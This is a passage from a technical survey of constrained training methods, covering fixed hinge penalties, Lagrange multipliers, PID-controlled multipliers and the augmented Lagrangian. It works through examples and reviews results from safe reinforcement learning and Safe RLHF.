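Nobody can check the gradient condition at every unsafe setting of a large network. Yang, Li and colleagues verified a related condition at the points their own training runs visited, which is reassuring about those runs but weak evidence about others. *Constrained Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with One Projection* (2026) gives a similarly modest guarantee for hinge penalties with non-convex constraints, that a feasible and approximately stationary point lies near the one training returns.

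Choosing a very large weight to be safe makes training less accurate. In reinforcement learning, each update relies on data from the previous policy, and Zhang, Shen and colleagues show that the resulting worst-case error grows in proportion to the weight. *CSPO* (2026) warns that large weights also amplify gradient noise and make policies too cautious.

In simulated robots, moderate hinge weights have still worked well. Zhang, Shen and colleagues rescaled their estimates of reward and cost to a standard size, and one fixed weight then gave good results on different tasks. A four-legged robot that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone earned a reward of 254 with the hinge, compared with 190 for a multiplier method. The hinge's average cost was 46 and the multiplier method's was 28, under a limit of 50, so the hinge earned more partly because it used more of the permitted cost.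 *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) likewise reports that a hinge weight of 5 worked across its tasks, although it could not estimate the multiplier that the weight was supposed to exceed. The evidence that a fixed hinge can be practical comes from these tests of trained policies, not from the exactness theorem.

### The cost of finding the weight

The right weight is rarely known before training, and each guess takes a full run to test. Ramirez and colleagues measured this on a small network that classified handwritten digits and could keep at most 50% of its connections active. They used a weighted sum and searched for the weight by bisection. They trained at a low and a high weight, tried one in between, and kept the half of the range that contained the target.

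| Run | Weight | Connections active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search took seven runs to get within one percentage point of the target, and the final network was still slightly over the limit. The second run had already met the limit with room to spare, and its training accuracy was 99.97%, practically the same as in every other run. An engineer who needed only a feasible and accurate network could have stopped there. The later runs were needed only to land closer to the limit, which would matter more in a task where using the rest of the limit earns a lot of reward.

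The right weight also depends on how reward and cost are scaled, because the weight converts units of cost into units of reward. A weight that suits one network or dataset may not suit the next. With several constraints, changing one weight shifts the costs that the others control, so simple bisection no longer works. A hinge needs less precise tuning than a weighted sum, since a range of weights can give the same answer, but the engineer still has to find that range.

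### The case for a fixed penalty

Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that fixed penalties have practical advantages. The engineer works with a single objective and a standard optimiser, and has no multiplier whose updates could oscillate. For soft preferences, moderate tuning is often enough to find an acceptable trade-off.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, recommend a fixed penalty for a safety requirement. They start from Safe RLHF, which uses a multiplier to limit a language model's average harm score. They object that multipliers make training unstable and take work to tune. They add that the guarantees for multiplier methods typically apply to an average over many training steps, and that averaging the parameters of a large model is impractical. They replace the multiplier with a hinge penalty that has a fixed weight of 20. After each batch of responses,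 the method computes the average harm score. If the score is over the limit, the update combines the reward term with 20 times the term that reduces harm. Otherwise, it uses only the reward term.

Their theorem assumes that all rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and that the penalty weight is at least R_max/ε. It states that a model that is optimal for the hinge objective then earns at least as much reward as the best feasible model and exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof does not assume convexity. A feasible model incurs no penalty, so the hinge optimum must earn enough extra reward to offset any penalty of its own, and a violation larger than ε would incur a penalty greater than any possible gain in reward. However, this argument works as written only if rewards are never negative. If they can be negative, the weight must be at least 2R_max/ε.

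The guarantee is weaker than the word "certifiable" suggests. It applies to the global optimum, which training a neural network may not find. It also limits only the average score, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge, and it permits a large violation at the weight they used, 20. If rewards range up to 10, the average can exceed the limit by 0.5 on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful).

The experimental results are more persuasive. Because the method also introduces a new cost model, Pandit and colleagues trained a model with each combination of cost model and objective. Human evaluators then judged the models' responses to the 200 prompts in JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests.

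| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | hinge | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | hinge | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The hinge raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and by 20.5 with the new one. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, ranked the four combinations in the same order. This is good evidence that a fixed hinge can outperform the multiplier in Safe RLHF, but weaker evidence against multipliers in general, because a better-tuned one might have closed some of the gap.

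Pandit and colleagues also varied the weight, which gives a rough test of whether the penalty is exact. An exact hinge has the same solution at every weight above its threshold. Many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe at weights between 3 and 10. A weight of 30 made all the plotted responses safe but noticeably less helpful, so they chose 20 as a compromise. With a weighted sum, helpfulness typically keeps falling as the weight rises. Noise in the batch averages could produce the same pattern by switching the hinge on when the true average is within the limit.

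Another possible cause is the limit d, which the published settings list as −0.4 and −0.5. Since the scores cannot be negative, a hinge with such a limit would never switch off. The minus sign may only be notation, though, because the plots draw the safety line at 0.5. Either way, the engineer has to search for the weight, and one full training cycle took about 235 hours of GPU time. A seven-run search like the one for the digit classifier would take more than 1,600 hours. Pandit and colleagues say the right weight depends on the task and suggest developing a stable way to adapt it during training.

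## Letting training set the penalty: Lagrange multipliers

With a Lagrange multiplier, the engineer chooses only the limit, and training looks for the penalty weight that meets it.

### The Lagrangian and its two updates

The method starts from a weighted sum but charges for cost relative to the limit. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(θ, λ) = J_R(θ) − λ(J_C(θ) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The constraint is enforced by choosing, for each system θ, the λ that makes L smallest. If the cost is over the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound. If the cost is under the limit, a positive λ would add a bonus, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. The θ that maximizes this smallest value of L must therefore satisfy the constraint and earn the most reward among the systems that do, so it solves the original problem.

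Training works in the opposite order. It finds the best system for a given λ and then adjusts λ. The score of that best system is the dual function:

D(λ) = max over θ of L(θ, λ)

D(λ) is never below the best feasible reward, because the best feasible system incurs no penalty and so scores at least its reward. Minimising D over λ gives the tightest upper bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best feasible reward. In the earlier cosine problem with a limit of 0.5, D is lowest at λ = 1, where it is −0.5. The best feasible reward is −0.87, so the gap is 0.37.

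In practice, training alternates between two gradient steps:

θ_new = θ + α(g_R − λ g_C)

λ_new = max(0, λ + η(J_C(θ_new) − d))

The first is an ordinary step on a weighted sum with weight λ. The second adds the excess cost, scaled by a step size η, to λ and keeps λ from going below zero. Ramirez and colleagues note that when η = 0, λ never changes and the method reduces to a fixed penalty.

They compared fixed weights with multipliers on a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values spread over six orders of magnitude, first as fixed weights and then as multiplier step sizes. None of the fixed weights came within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. The multiplier runs reached 84% accuracy at the target, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed weight. They acknowledge that a finer search might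 have found a good fixed weight. The step size needs less precise tuning because it affects how quickly λ reaches the right value, while a fixed weight has to be set to that value.

### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian subtracts λ units of reward for each unit of cost above the limit and adds λ units for each unit below it. The update raises λ when cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when cost is below the limit. At the optimum of a convex problem, the multiplier λ* equals the slope of the trade-off curve, which is the reward that training could gain per unit of extra cost allowed. In the two-parameter example, λ* is 2 at a limit of 1, falls to 1 at a limit of 1.5, and is zero at limits of 2 or more.

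The multiplier gives the reward gained per unit of loosening the limit only when the change is small. Moving the limit from 1 to 2 gains 1 unit of reward, not 2, because the multiplier falls as the limit loosens. The multiplier measures how much reward is lost to the chosen limit rather than how bad a collision is, so a strict limit on a trivial harm can have a high multiplier.

Loosening a cost limit by the same amount can raise reward much more on one task than on another. Spoor and colleagues used Lagrange multipliers to train simulated robots at cost limits of 10 and 25. On a task where the robot had to reach goals, the looser limit raised the average reward from 6.6 to 22.8, or about one unit of reward per unit of cost. It made almost no difference on a circling task, where the reward was about 42 at both limits.

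### The example, step by step

Suppose training maximises the Lagrangian exactly between multiplier updates. In the two-parameter example, the best response to λ is x = 2 − λ/2 and y = 1. The cost is x and the limit is 1, so the excess is 1 − λ/2 and the update becomes

λ_new = max(0, λ + η(1 − λ/2))

Starting from λ = 0, three step sizes give very different runs.

| Update | λ (η = 1) | x (η = 1) | λ (η = 3) | x (η = 3) | λ (η = 5) | x (η = 5) |
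|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.125 | 2.25 | 0.875 | 5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.0625 | 1.875 | 1.0625 | 0 | 2 |

Until λ hits zero, each update with step size η multiplies its distance from 2 by 1 − η/2. With a step size of 1, the distance halves each time and λ approaches 2 from below, so every system along the way is unsafe. With a step size of 3, λ overshoots 2 each time and lands alternately above and below it, so every second system is safe. With a step size of 4, λ jumps between 0 and 4 forever, and with larger steps it never settles either.

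The violations in the first run were unavoidable. A multiplier that starts at zero can rise only through excess cost, so reaching λ* takes a total excess of λ*/η. With a step size of 1, the excesses 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on add up to λ* = 2. Starting at λ = 4 instead would give x = 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, which approaches the limit from below but earns less reward early on. This requires guessing that λ* is below 4. Ramirez and colleagues regard any non-zero starting value as a hand-picked weight, though one that training can correct.

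### What convexity guarantees

The standard guarantee needs two conditions. The problem must be convex, and some system must satisfy the constraint with room to spare, which is Slater's condition. Together they ensure that the duality gap is zero and that a finite λ* exists. The spare room also bounds the price. If a system with reward R_0 is s units below the limit, then its score at λ* is R_0 + λ*s. This can't exceed the best feasible reward R*, so

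λ* ≤ (R* − R_0)/s

In the example, the point (0, 1) has reward −4 and satisfies the constraint with one unit to spare, so λ* is at most 3. The bound becomes useless as s shrinks to zero, which is why a cost limit of zero causes problems.

The guarantee usually applies to the average of all the systems that training passes through. Each update raises λ by at least η times the excess, since the floor at zero can only push λ up. If λ starts at zero and equals λ_t after t updates, the average excess is therefore at most

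λ_t / (ηt)

If λ stays bounded, the average violation shrinks towards zero. When the cost is convex, averaging the parameters gives a system whose cost is no higher than the average cost. The averaged system can still fall short on reward by an amount proportional to the step size η. A smaller η reduces this shortfall but makes the violation shrink more slowly. The usual compromise makes both shrink in proportion to 1/√t, so reducing them tenfold takes a hundred times as many updates.

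*On the Convergence Time of Dual Subgradient Methods for Strongly Convex Programs*, by Yu and Neely, gives this rate for general convex problems when training solves the inner problem exactly. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, ten times the accuracy takes only ten times as many updates. Yu and Neely also propose averaging only the latter half of the run, which can be much faster still. In the example, after 100 systems with a step size of 1, the full average exceeds the limit by 0.02, almost entirely because of the first few systems, while the average of the last 50 exceeds it by less than a trillionth.

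Exact maximisation is rarely practical for a large model. *A Primal-Dual Type Algorithm with the O(1/t) Convergence Rate* (Yu and Neely, 2016) reports that averages also converge at a rate of 1/√t with a single gradient step between multiplier updates. Its modified method improves this to 1/t for smooth convex problems. *Approximate Primal Solutions and Rate Analysis in Dual Subgradient Methods* (2007) bounds the average's constraint violation and reward after each update, so an engineer can decide when to stop.

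None of these results guarantees that the system is safe during training. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, report that multiplier methods often violate the constraint during training, because the current λ may still be too low. These violations matter little in a simulator, but they are a serious problem for a robot that learns around people.

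The final system may also be worse than the average. For one class of convex problems, *Iteration complexity analysis of dual first order methods for conic convex programming* (2014) proves a convergence rate of 1/k for the average after k updates but only 1/√k for the last system. Spoor and colleagues tested neural-network policies, which the convex theory doesn't cover. Plain multiplier updates finished within a cost limit of 10 on all four navigation tasks, but slightly exceeded a limit of 25 on three of them, with average costs between 25.4 and 26.7.

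### Why learning a policy is a special case

Policy learning is not convex, even in a small problem without a neural network. Suppose a robot reaches its goal only if it moves forward at two places in a row. One policy always moves forward and another never does. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that moves forward half the time at each place, so it succeeds in a quarter of its trips, which is less than the two original policies' average success rate of a half.

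The problem becomes convex when each policy is described by its visitation frequencies, meaning how often it visits each state and takes each action there, as Fan and colleagues did. Averaging the two policies' frequencies gives a policy under which the robot moves forward at the first place half the time. It reaches the second place only on those trips, and it always moves forward there. This policy succeeds half the time, which is the average of the two policies' success rates.

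Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, use this to prove that the multiplier method has no gap if the policy can be any rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, and some policy must have cost to spare. In terms of reward and cost, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take two cost limits and the best policy for each.
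2. Average the visitation frequencies of the two policies. The set of achievable frequencies is convex, so some policy has exactly these averaged frequencies.
3. Reward and cost are weighted sums of the frequencies. The new policy's reward is therefore the average of the two rewards, and its cost is at most the average of the two limits.
4. The best reward at the middle limit is at least this high. The trade-off curve therefore never sags between two of its points.
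5. Because the curve doesn't sag and some policy has cost to spare, a straight line with a finite slope can touch the curve at the chosen limit and stay on or above it everywhere else. That slope is λ*, and the gap is zero.

The cosine problem has a gap because its single parameter cannot represent a mixture. An even mixture of its two endpoints would give −0.5, which is the lowest value of D.

A neural network can't represent every policy, so some error returns. Suppose that for any policy, the network can match its action probabilities in every state to within a total difference of ε. Let B_R and B_C be the largest possible reward and cost of one step. Paternain and colleagues show that the value found by optimising over multipliers is then at most

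(B_R + λB_C) ε / (1 − γ)

below the best reward of an unrestricted policy. Here λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. With rewards and costs up to 1, λ = 2, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 3, when the total discounted reward can be at most 100. With ε = 0.1 it is 30. Small errors matter more when the policy looks further ahead, because each one changes which states the system visits later.

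They tested this in a grid world where an agent could reach its goal over a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one. The constraint required the agent to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap nearly vanished when they maximised the Lagrangian exactly, and shrank more slowly when they took a single gradient step between multiplier updates. Forcing the agent to treat neighbouring squares alike widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent never learned a successful policy.

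The theorem's convergence result assumes that the learning algorithm comes close to the global maximum of the Lagrangian for every λ, but a neural network can get stuck far from it. Paternain and colleagues also point out that many networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network, whatever its size, can't alternate between hard left and hard right without often choosing the directions in between.

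### Why a zero gap is not enough

Even if the gap is zero and training finds λ* exactly, the policy it returns may be wrong. Suppose a system chooses between two actions. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit on the average cost is 0.3. The best policy chooses A 30% of the time and earns 0.3. If p is the probability of A, the Lagrangian is

p − λ(p − 0.3) = (1 − λ)p + 0.3λ

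If λ is below 1, the best response is always A, whose constraint value is more than three times the limit. If λ is above 1, the best response is always B, which earns no reward. At λ = 1 the Lagrangian is 0.3 for every p, so the gap is zero, but the correct policy ties with all the others, as it did in the earlier two-path example. The two-parameter example avoids this problem because its reward is curved, so each λ has a single best response that shifts smoothly as λ changes.

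With a step size of 0.3, each use of A raises λ by 0.21 and each use of B lowers it by 0.09. Starting from zero, the system chooses A five times while λ climbs to 1.05. It then repeats the sequence B, A, B, B, A, B, B, B, A, B forever. Three of every ten choices in this cycle are A, so the long-run average is right. But whenever training stops, the current policy either always chooses A or always chooses B.

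Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every optimal policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but that a policy that maximises it need not be optimal. They expect policies to tie for the maximum often, because an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained one often needs randomness. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) use the term "scalarization fallacy" in *ReLOAD* for the assumption that maximising a reward with the multipliers fixed at their optimal values solves the constrained problem. Cost limits near the highest or lowest achievable cost are an exception, because one objective then dominates.

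Moskovitz and colleagues also saw the switching in a neural network. They trained a simulated walker to keep its height below a limit. In a single run, the walker swung between walking normally and lying on the ground, but learning curves averaged over several runs looked stable.

One remedy is to use the average policy. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) starts each run by randomly picking one of the policies from training, which averages their visitation frequencies. In a small problem, an engineer can then compute a single policy with the same frequencies. With a neural network, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it impractical to store every past version, and averaging the parameters doesn't work. Suppose the policy chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise chooses B, and training alternates between θ = 10, where it nearly always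 chooses A, and θ = −10, where it nearly always chooses B. Averaging these parameters in the ratio 30 to 70 gives θ = −4, so the policy chooses A only 1.8% of the time instead of about 30%.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep updating λ after training. Their policy takes λ as an extra input and learns during training how to respond well to each value. When the system falls behind on a requirement, λ rises, which shifts the policy toward catching up. They tested this on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 long runs. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the system may violate a requirement for a while and make up for it later.

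Another approach is to change the training problem so that each λ has one best response. In the two-action example, one could add a small bonus for randomness, equal to 0.1 times the entropy of the choice, which is largest when A and B are equally likely. The best response is then p = 1/(1 + e^(10(λ − 1))), which falls smoothly as λ rises. With the same step size of 0.3, λ settles at about 1.085 and p at 0.3, so the last policy is the right one. However, p stays above 0.3 on the way there, so the earlier policies are still unsafe.

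*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) tests a method with added terms of this kind. The method's early oscillations died out, whereas a standard multiplier method kept oscillating and ended with a policy that broke the constraint. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) also analyses a Lagrangian with added terms. Moskovitz and colleagues leave the Lagrangian unchanged and damp the oscillations by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one. They prove that correcting only the policy or only the multiplier in this way is not always enough. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that several guarantees for the last policy require Slater's condition and cover only a single constraint.

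## Keeping multipliers stable in real training runs

The convex guarantees apply when training finds the best system for each λ and measures its cost exactly. In practice, training changes the neural network only slightly between multiplier updates and estimates its cost from a batch of episodes. Multipliers then fail in a few ways, which an engineer can usually spot by plotting the cost and the multiplier together.

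### What goes wrong and how it looks in the logs

| Pattern in the logs | Usual cause |
|---|---|
| Cost swings around the limit, and the multiplier swings a quarter of a cycle later | The multiplier depends on accumulated past excess |
| Cost stays over the limit for a long time while the multiplier slowly climbs | The multiplier's step size is too small |
| The multiplier climbs forever and the cost no longer falls | No system meets the limit, or training is stuck |
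| The multiplier rises in jumps and never comes down | The limit is zero and the cost is never negative |

The two-parameter example oscillates if training takes one gradient step at a time. With a step size of 0.1 for the parameters and 2 for the multiplier λ, training that starts at x = 2, where the reward is highest, brings the cost below the limit of 1 after four steps. By then λ has added up the earlier violations and peaked at 4.8, although the correct value is 2. The penalty pushes the cost down to 0.52 before λ shrinks enough to let the cost rise again. λ then drops to 0.69, which is too low, and the cost climbs back to 1.23.

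λ rises as long as the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling. It therefore peaks when the cost comes back down to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost itself peaked. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found this pattern in the logs of a simulated four-legged robot. If the cycle is longer than the run, the engineer sees only its first part, a long violation with a slowly rising multiplier.

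A larger multiplier step size shortens the delay but makes the multiplier less stable. As Stooke and colleagues increased the step size, the cost swings became shorter and smaller and finally disappeared. But the multiplier began jumping between extremes from one update to the next, and the robot earned less reward. With a steadier multiplier, the robot could learn from the reward at every update.

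A multiplier grows without end when no system can meet the limit. The earlier example of incompatible limits required x to be at most 1 and at least 1.5. If each limit has its own multiplier, x settles at 1.25, where it violates both limits by 0.25. Both multipliers grow by 0.25η at every update, but x stays at 1.25 because they push it in opposite directions. However, endless growth does not prove that a limit is impossible to meet. In the cosine problem, a run stuck at x = π/2 stays there whatever the multiplier's value, even though feasible points exist.

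A very large multiplier λ leaves the reward with little influence on the update. Stooke and colleagues divide the whole update by 1 + λ to keep its size steady, so at λ = 99 the reward has only 1% of the weight. Many implementations cap the multiplier for this reason. While λ is at the cap, the method is the same as a fixed penalty with that weight.

With a cost limit of zero and a cost that is never negative, λ can never fall, because each update adds η times the cost. If η is 0.1 and the measured costs add up to 300 early in training, λ reaches 30 and can't drop below it, even if a value of 3 would be enough to keep the trained system safe. A small positive limit lets λ fall whenever the cost is below that limit. A cost that can go negative, such as the required clearance minus the smallest clearance on a trip, also lets λ fall. SB-TRPO, which the next section covers, doesn't use a multiplier.

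### Proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues treated the multiplier as the output of a controller, like the one that holds a car at a set speed. The plain multiplier update is integral control, because its output is a running sum of past errors. Engineers usually combine it with a proportional term and a derivative term, which gives a PID controller:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

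- Δ is the current excess, J_C − d.
- I is the running sum of Δ, which cannot go below zero.
- ∂ is the rise in cost since the last measurement, or zero if the cost fell.

The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. With K_P = K_D = 0, this is the plain method with step size K_I.

The proportional term shrinks as soon as the cost does, so the penalty falls before the system overshoots. But this term is zero when the cost equals the limit, where the system still needs a multiplier of λ*, which the integral term supplies. The derivative term can raise the multiplier before a violation. If the cost rises from 15 to 22 under a limit of 25, the integral falls by 3, but the derivative term adds 7K_D to the multiplier. The derivative term is set to zero when the cost falls so that it never slows a recovery.

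Adding a proportional term with K_P = 4 to the oscillating example, with the integral gain still at 2, changes the run as follows.

| Step | Cost, integral only | λ, integral only | Cost with proportional term | λ with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 3.60 | 1.40 | 4.40 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 4.82 | 0.94 | 2.58 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 2.72 | 0.92 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.96 |
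| 13 | 1.23 | 1.76 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

After step 2, the run with the proportional term never exceeds the limit by more than 0.002.

Stooke and colleagues explain the effect with a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which training behaves like a weight on a spring. The multiplier acts as the spring and pulls the system towards the limit. The friction that damps the swings comes from the curvature of the loss plus λ times the curvature of the cost. In the example this curvature is 2, and the proportional term adds 4, which triples the friction. With a neural network, the curvature can be negative in some directions, and the swings grow in those directions unless the proportional term adds enough friction to outweigh it.

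In their experiments, control with proportional and integral terms (gains K_P and K_I) damped most of the four-legged robot's cost swings while keeping its reward high. They also totaled the excess cost over whole training runs on four tasks. The proportional term lowered this total wherever K_I was below 0.1, and above that the fast integral term dominated. On one task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. But a difference between two noisy costs is noisier than either, so they had to smooth the proportional and derivative terms.

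The gains also depend on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies λ* by 10, so every gain has to grow in proportion. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient at each update. Learning was then nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian is a much older remedy, from 1969. It combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty of strength ρ. With g = J_C(θ) − d, training maximises

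J_R(θ) − [max(0, λ + ρg)² − λ²] / (2ρ)

When g is at least −λ/ρ, meaning the system is over the limit or close to it, the objective equals J_R − λg − (ρ/2)g². When g is lower than that, the amount subtracted from J_R is constant, so reducing the cost further does not by itself increase the objective.

In the two-parameter example, a plain quadratic penalty needed a weight above 198 to bring the violation under 0.01. The augmented method does this with ρ = 10. In its classical form, training maximises the objective fully, adds ρ times the excess to λ, and repeats. Starting from λ = 0, the excess is 0.167, then 0.028, then 0.005, shrinking sixfold each time. The violation can keep shrinking because λ gradually replaces the quadratic term as the source of pressure on cost, and λ can apply that pressure without a violation.

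With a neural network, engineers take a gradient step instead of solving the full maximisation. That step weights the cost gradient by max(0, λ + ρg), where λ is the multiplier and ρg adds an immediate response to the current excess.

### Why the two remedies are the same

Proportional-integral control worked well in practice but had little theory behind it, while the augmented Lagrangian had decades of theory. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, proved that they are the same method when the constraint is an equality, J_C = d. The argument compares the weights that the two methods put on the cost gradient:

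1. In the augmented method, the weight at step t is m_t = λ_t + ρg_t.
2. After the parameters move, the multiplier changes by the plain rule, λ_(t+1) = λ_t + ηg_(t+1).
3. The weight therefore changes by m_(t+1) − m_t = ηg_(t+1) + ρ(g_(t+1) − g_t).
4. A proportional-integral controller with K_I = η and K_P = ρ changes its multiplier by exactly this amount.

If the starting values match, both methods compute the same gradient at every step and so train the same system. This remains true with an optimiser such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter.

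Safety limits are inequalities, and on inequalities the two methods can produce different runs because the augmented method applies the floor at zero in two places and the controller applies it in one. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that both methods still settle at the same points. Under standard regularity conditions, with a large enough ρ and small enough steps, these points are exactly the strict local solutions of the constrained problem. Plain multiplier updates can miss some of these solutions. The guarantee holds only for runs that start close enough to a solution, and that solution may be far worse than the best one.

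The equivalence requires a single gradient step between multiplier updates. If training takes several steps, only the first matches the augmented method. The rest keep the multiplier fixed and follow the ordinary Lagrangian, which may push the system away from the solution. The equivalence also fails for optimisers that use second derivatives. In both cases, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly.

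This restriction matters because researchers have tested PID control mostly on simulated robots, which they usually train with PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm that takes many gradient steps on each batch of episodes. Spoor and colleagues, for example, ran 20 rounds of updates per batch. The theorem makes it less surprising that proportional control works on these robots, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

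A larger K_P makes more solutions reachable and damps oscillation, but too large a value makes the problem badly conditioned, with some directions much steeper than others. In the two-parameter example, the oscillation disappears at a K_P of about 5. Above 17, each step overshoots so far that x never settles, unless the engineer reduces the parameter step size. The right range depends on the curvature at the solution, which isn't known in advance. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest borrowing the classical schedule for ρ, which raises ρ whenever the violation isn't shrinking fast enough.

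### Damping the cosine problem

At the correct multiplier, the best feasible point of the cosine problem sits at the top of an arch, so gradient descent moves away from it. Adding (ρ/2)(sin x − ε)² bends the arch upwards around that point. There, the original curvature is −1/√(1 − ε²), and the new term contributes ρ(1 − ε²). The point becomes the bottom of a valley when

ρ > 1 / (1 − ε²)^(3/2)

For a limit of 0.5, this is about 1.54. A limit of 0.8 requires 4.6, and a limit of 0.9 requires about 12.

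Ramirez and colleagues solved the problem with a proportional-integral controller at limits from 0.1 to 0.8. Each run started at x = 0.5 with λ = 0, and the damping was equivalent to ρ = 12. After 1,000 iterations, x matched the exact solution to three digits at every limit tested, and λ had reached its correct value. Without the proportional term, x either oscillated or got stuck at 0 or π/2. Damping would not help a run that started at π/2, because the cost gradient is still zero there.

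### How much tuning a multiplier needs

In the classifier comparison from the previous section, 15 of the 20 values worked as multiplier step sizes, but none worked as a fixed penalty weight. The fixed weights failed because meeting the constraint required a multiplier of 1.83, which fell between two values on the grid, 1 and 2.15. As fixed weights, those two values gave average predicted probabilities of 54% and 75%, against a target of 70%. Both reached the target exactly when used as step sizes, as did every larger value up to 100.

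The five step sizes that failed were the smallest. One was zero, which keeps the multiplier at zero, and the other four raised it too slowly. The violation was at most 20 percentage points and training lasted 10,000 iterations, so a step size of 0.0001 could raise the multiplier by no more than 0.2. An engineer can recognise this slow growth because the multiplier is still rising when training ends, whereas a poor fixed weight gives no such sign. The remedy is a larger step size or a longer run.

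Plain multiplier updates succeeded without damping, but this was an easy test, with a linear model, 400 data points and exact gradients at every step. With noisy cost estimates, a step size of 100 would be far too large, because each error in the estimate would move the multiplier by 100 times the size of the error.

### A large comparison on simulated robots

Spoor and colleagues ran a much harder test on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. In four, a simple robot moves around hazards, and in the other four, a simulated walker or animal runs under a speed limit. For each task, they first trained with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to trace the trade-off curve. They then compared three ways of meeting a cost limit, using two limits per task: a fixed multiplier chosen from the curve, plain multiplier updates, and a proportional-integral controller. They repeated everything with ten random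 seeds, for a total of 2,480 runs.

The table shows some of the results, with the average reward followed by the average cost in brackets.

| Task and limit | Fixed multiplier | Plain updates | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| Circle, 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| Button, 25 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7) | 5.4 (24.9) |
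| Walker2d, 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 (284) | 2,940 (315) | 3,366 (387) |

Among the methods whose average cost met the limit, plain updates earned the most reward in seven of the 16 settings, the controller in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining setting, the Goal task with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit.

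On the Goal task with a limit of 10, the controller earned more than three times the reward of plain updates, but at almost three times the permitted cost. Its average cost was nearly the same at both limits, so it barely responded to the stricter one. Its small gains may explain this, since K_P and K_I were both 0.0001, while the step size for plain updates was 0.035. When the cost exceeds the limit by 17, the integral term grows by only 0.0017 per update. If the multiplier updates once per batch, adding 1 to it would take about 590 of the run's 1,750 batches. Spoor and colleagues tested only this setting and acknowledge that others might behave differently.

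They attribute the mixed results to the shapes of the trade-off curves. On the Circle task, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20, where a small error in cost loses a lot of reward, and nearly flat above it, where the same error loses almost none. On the Button task, the slope is roughly constant. The Hopper curve is steep up to a cost of 25, flatter until about 300, and then steep again. A rule that reacts too slowly or too strongly therefore loses a different amount of reward on each task and at each limit.

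The ranking also depends on small differences near the limit. A method with an average cost of 25.4 fails and one with 24.9 passes, although costs vary by several units between seeds. Plain updates exceeded the limit in four of the 16 settings, by at most 11%. The controller exceeded it in seven, by up to 175%. I read this as evidence that plain updates are a reasonable default and that a controller needs tuned gains, but not that controllers are worse in general.

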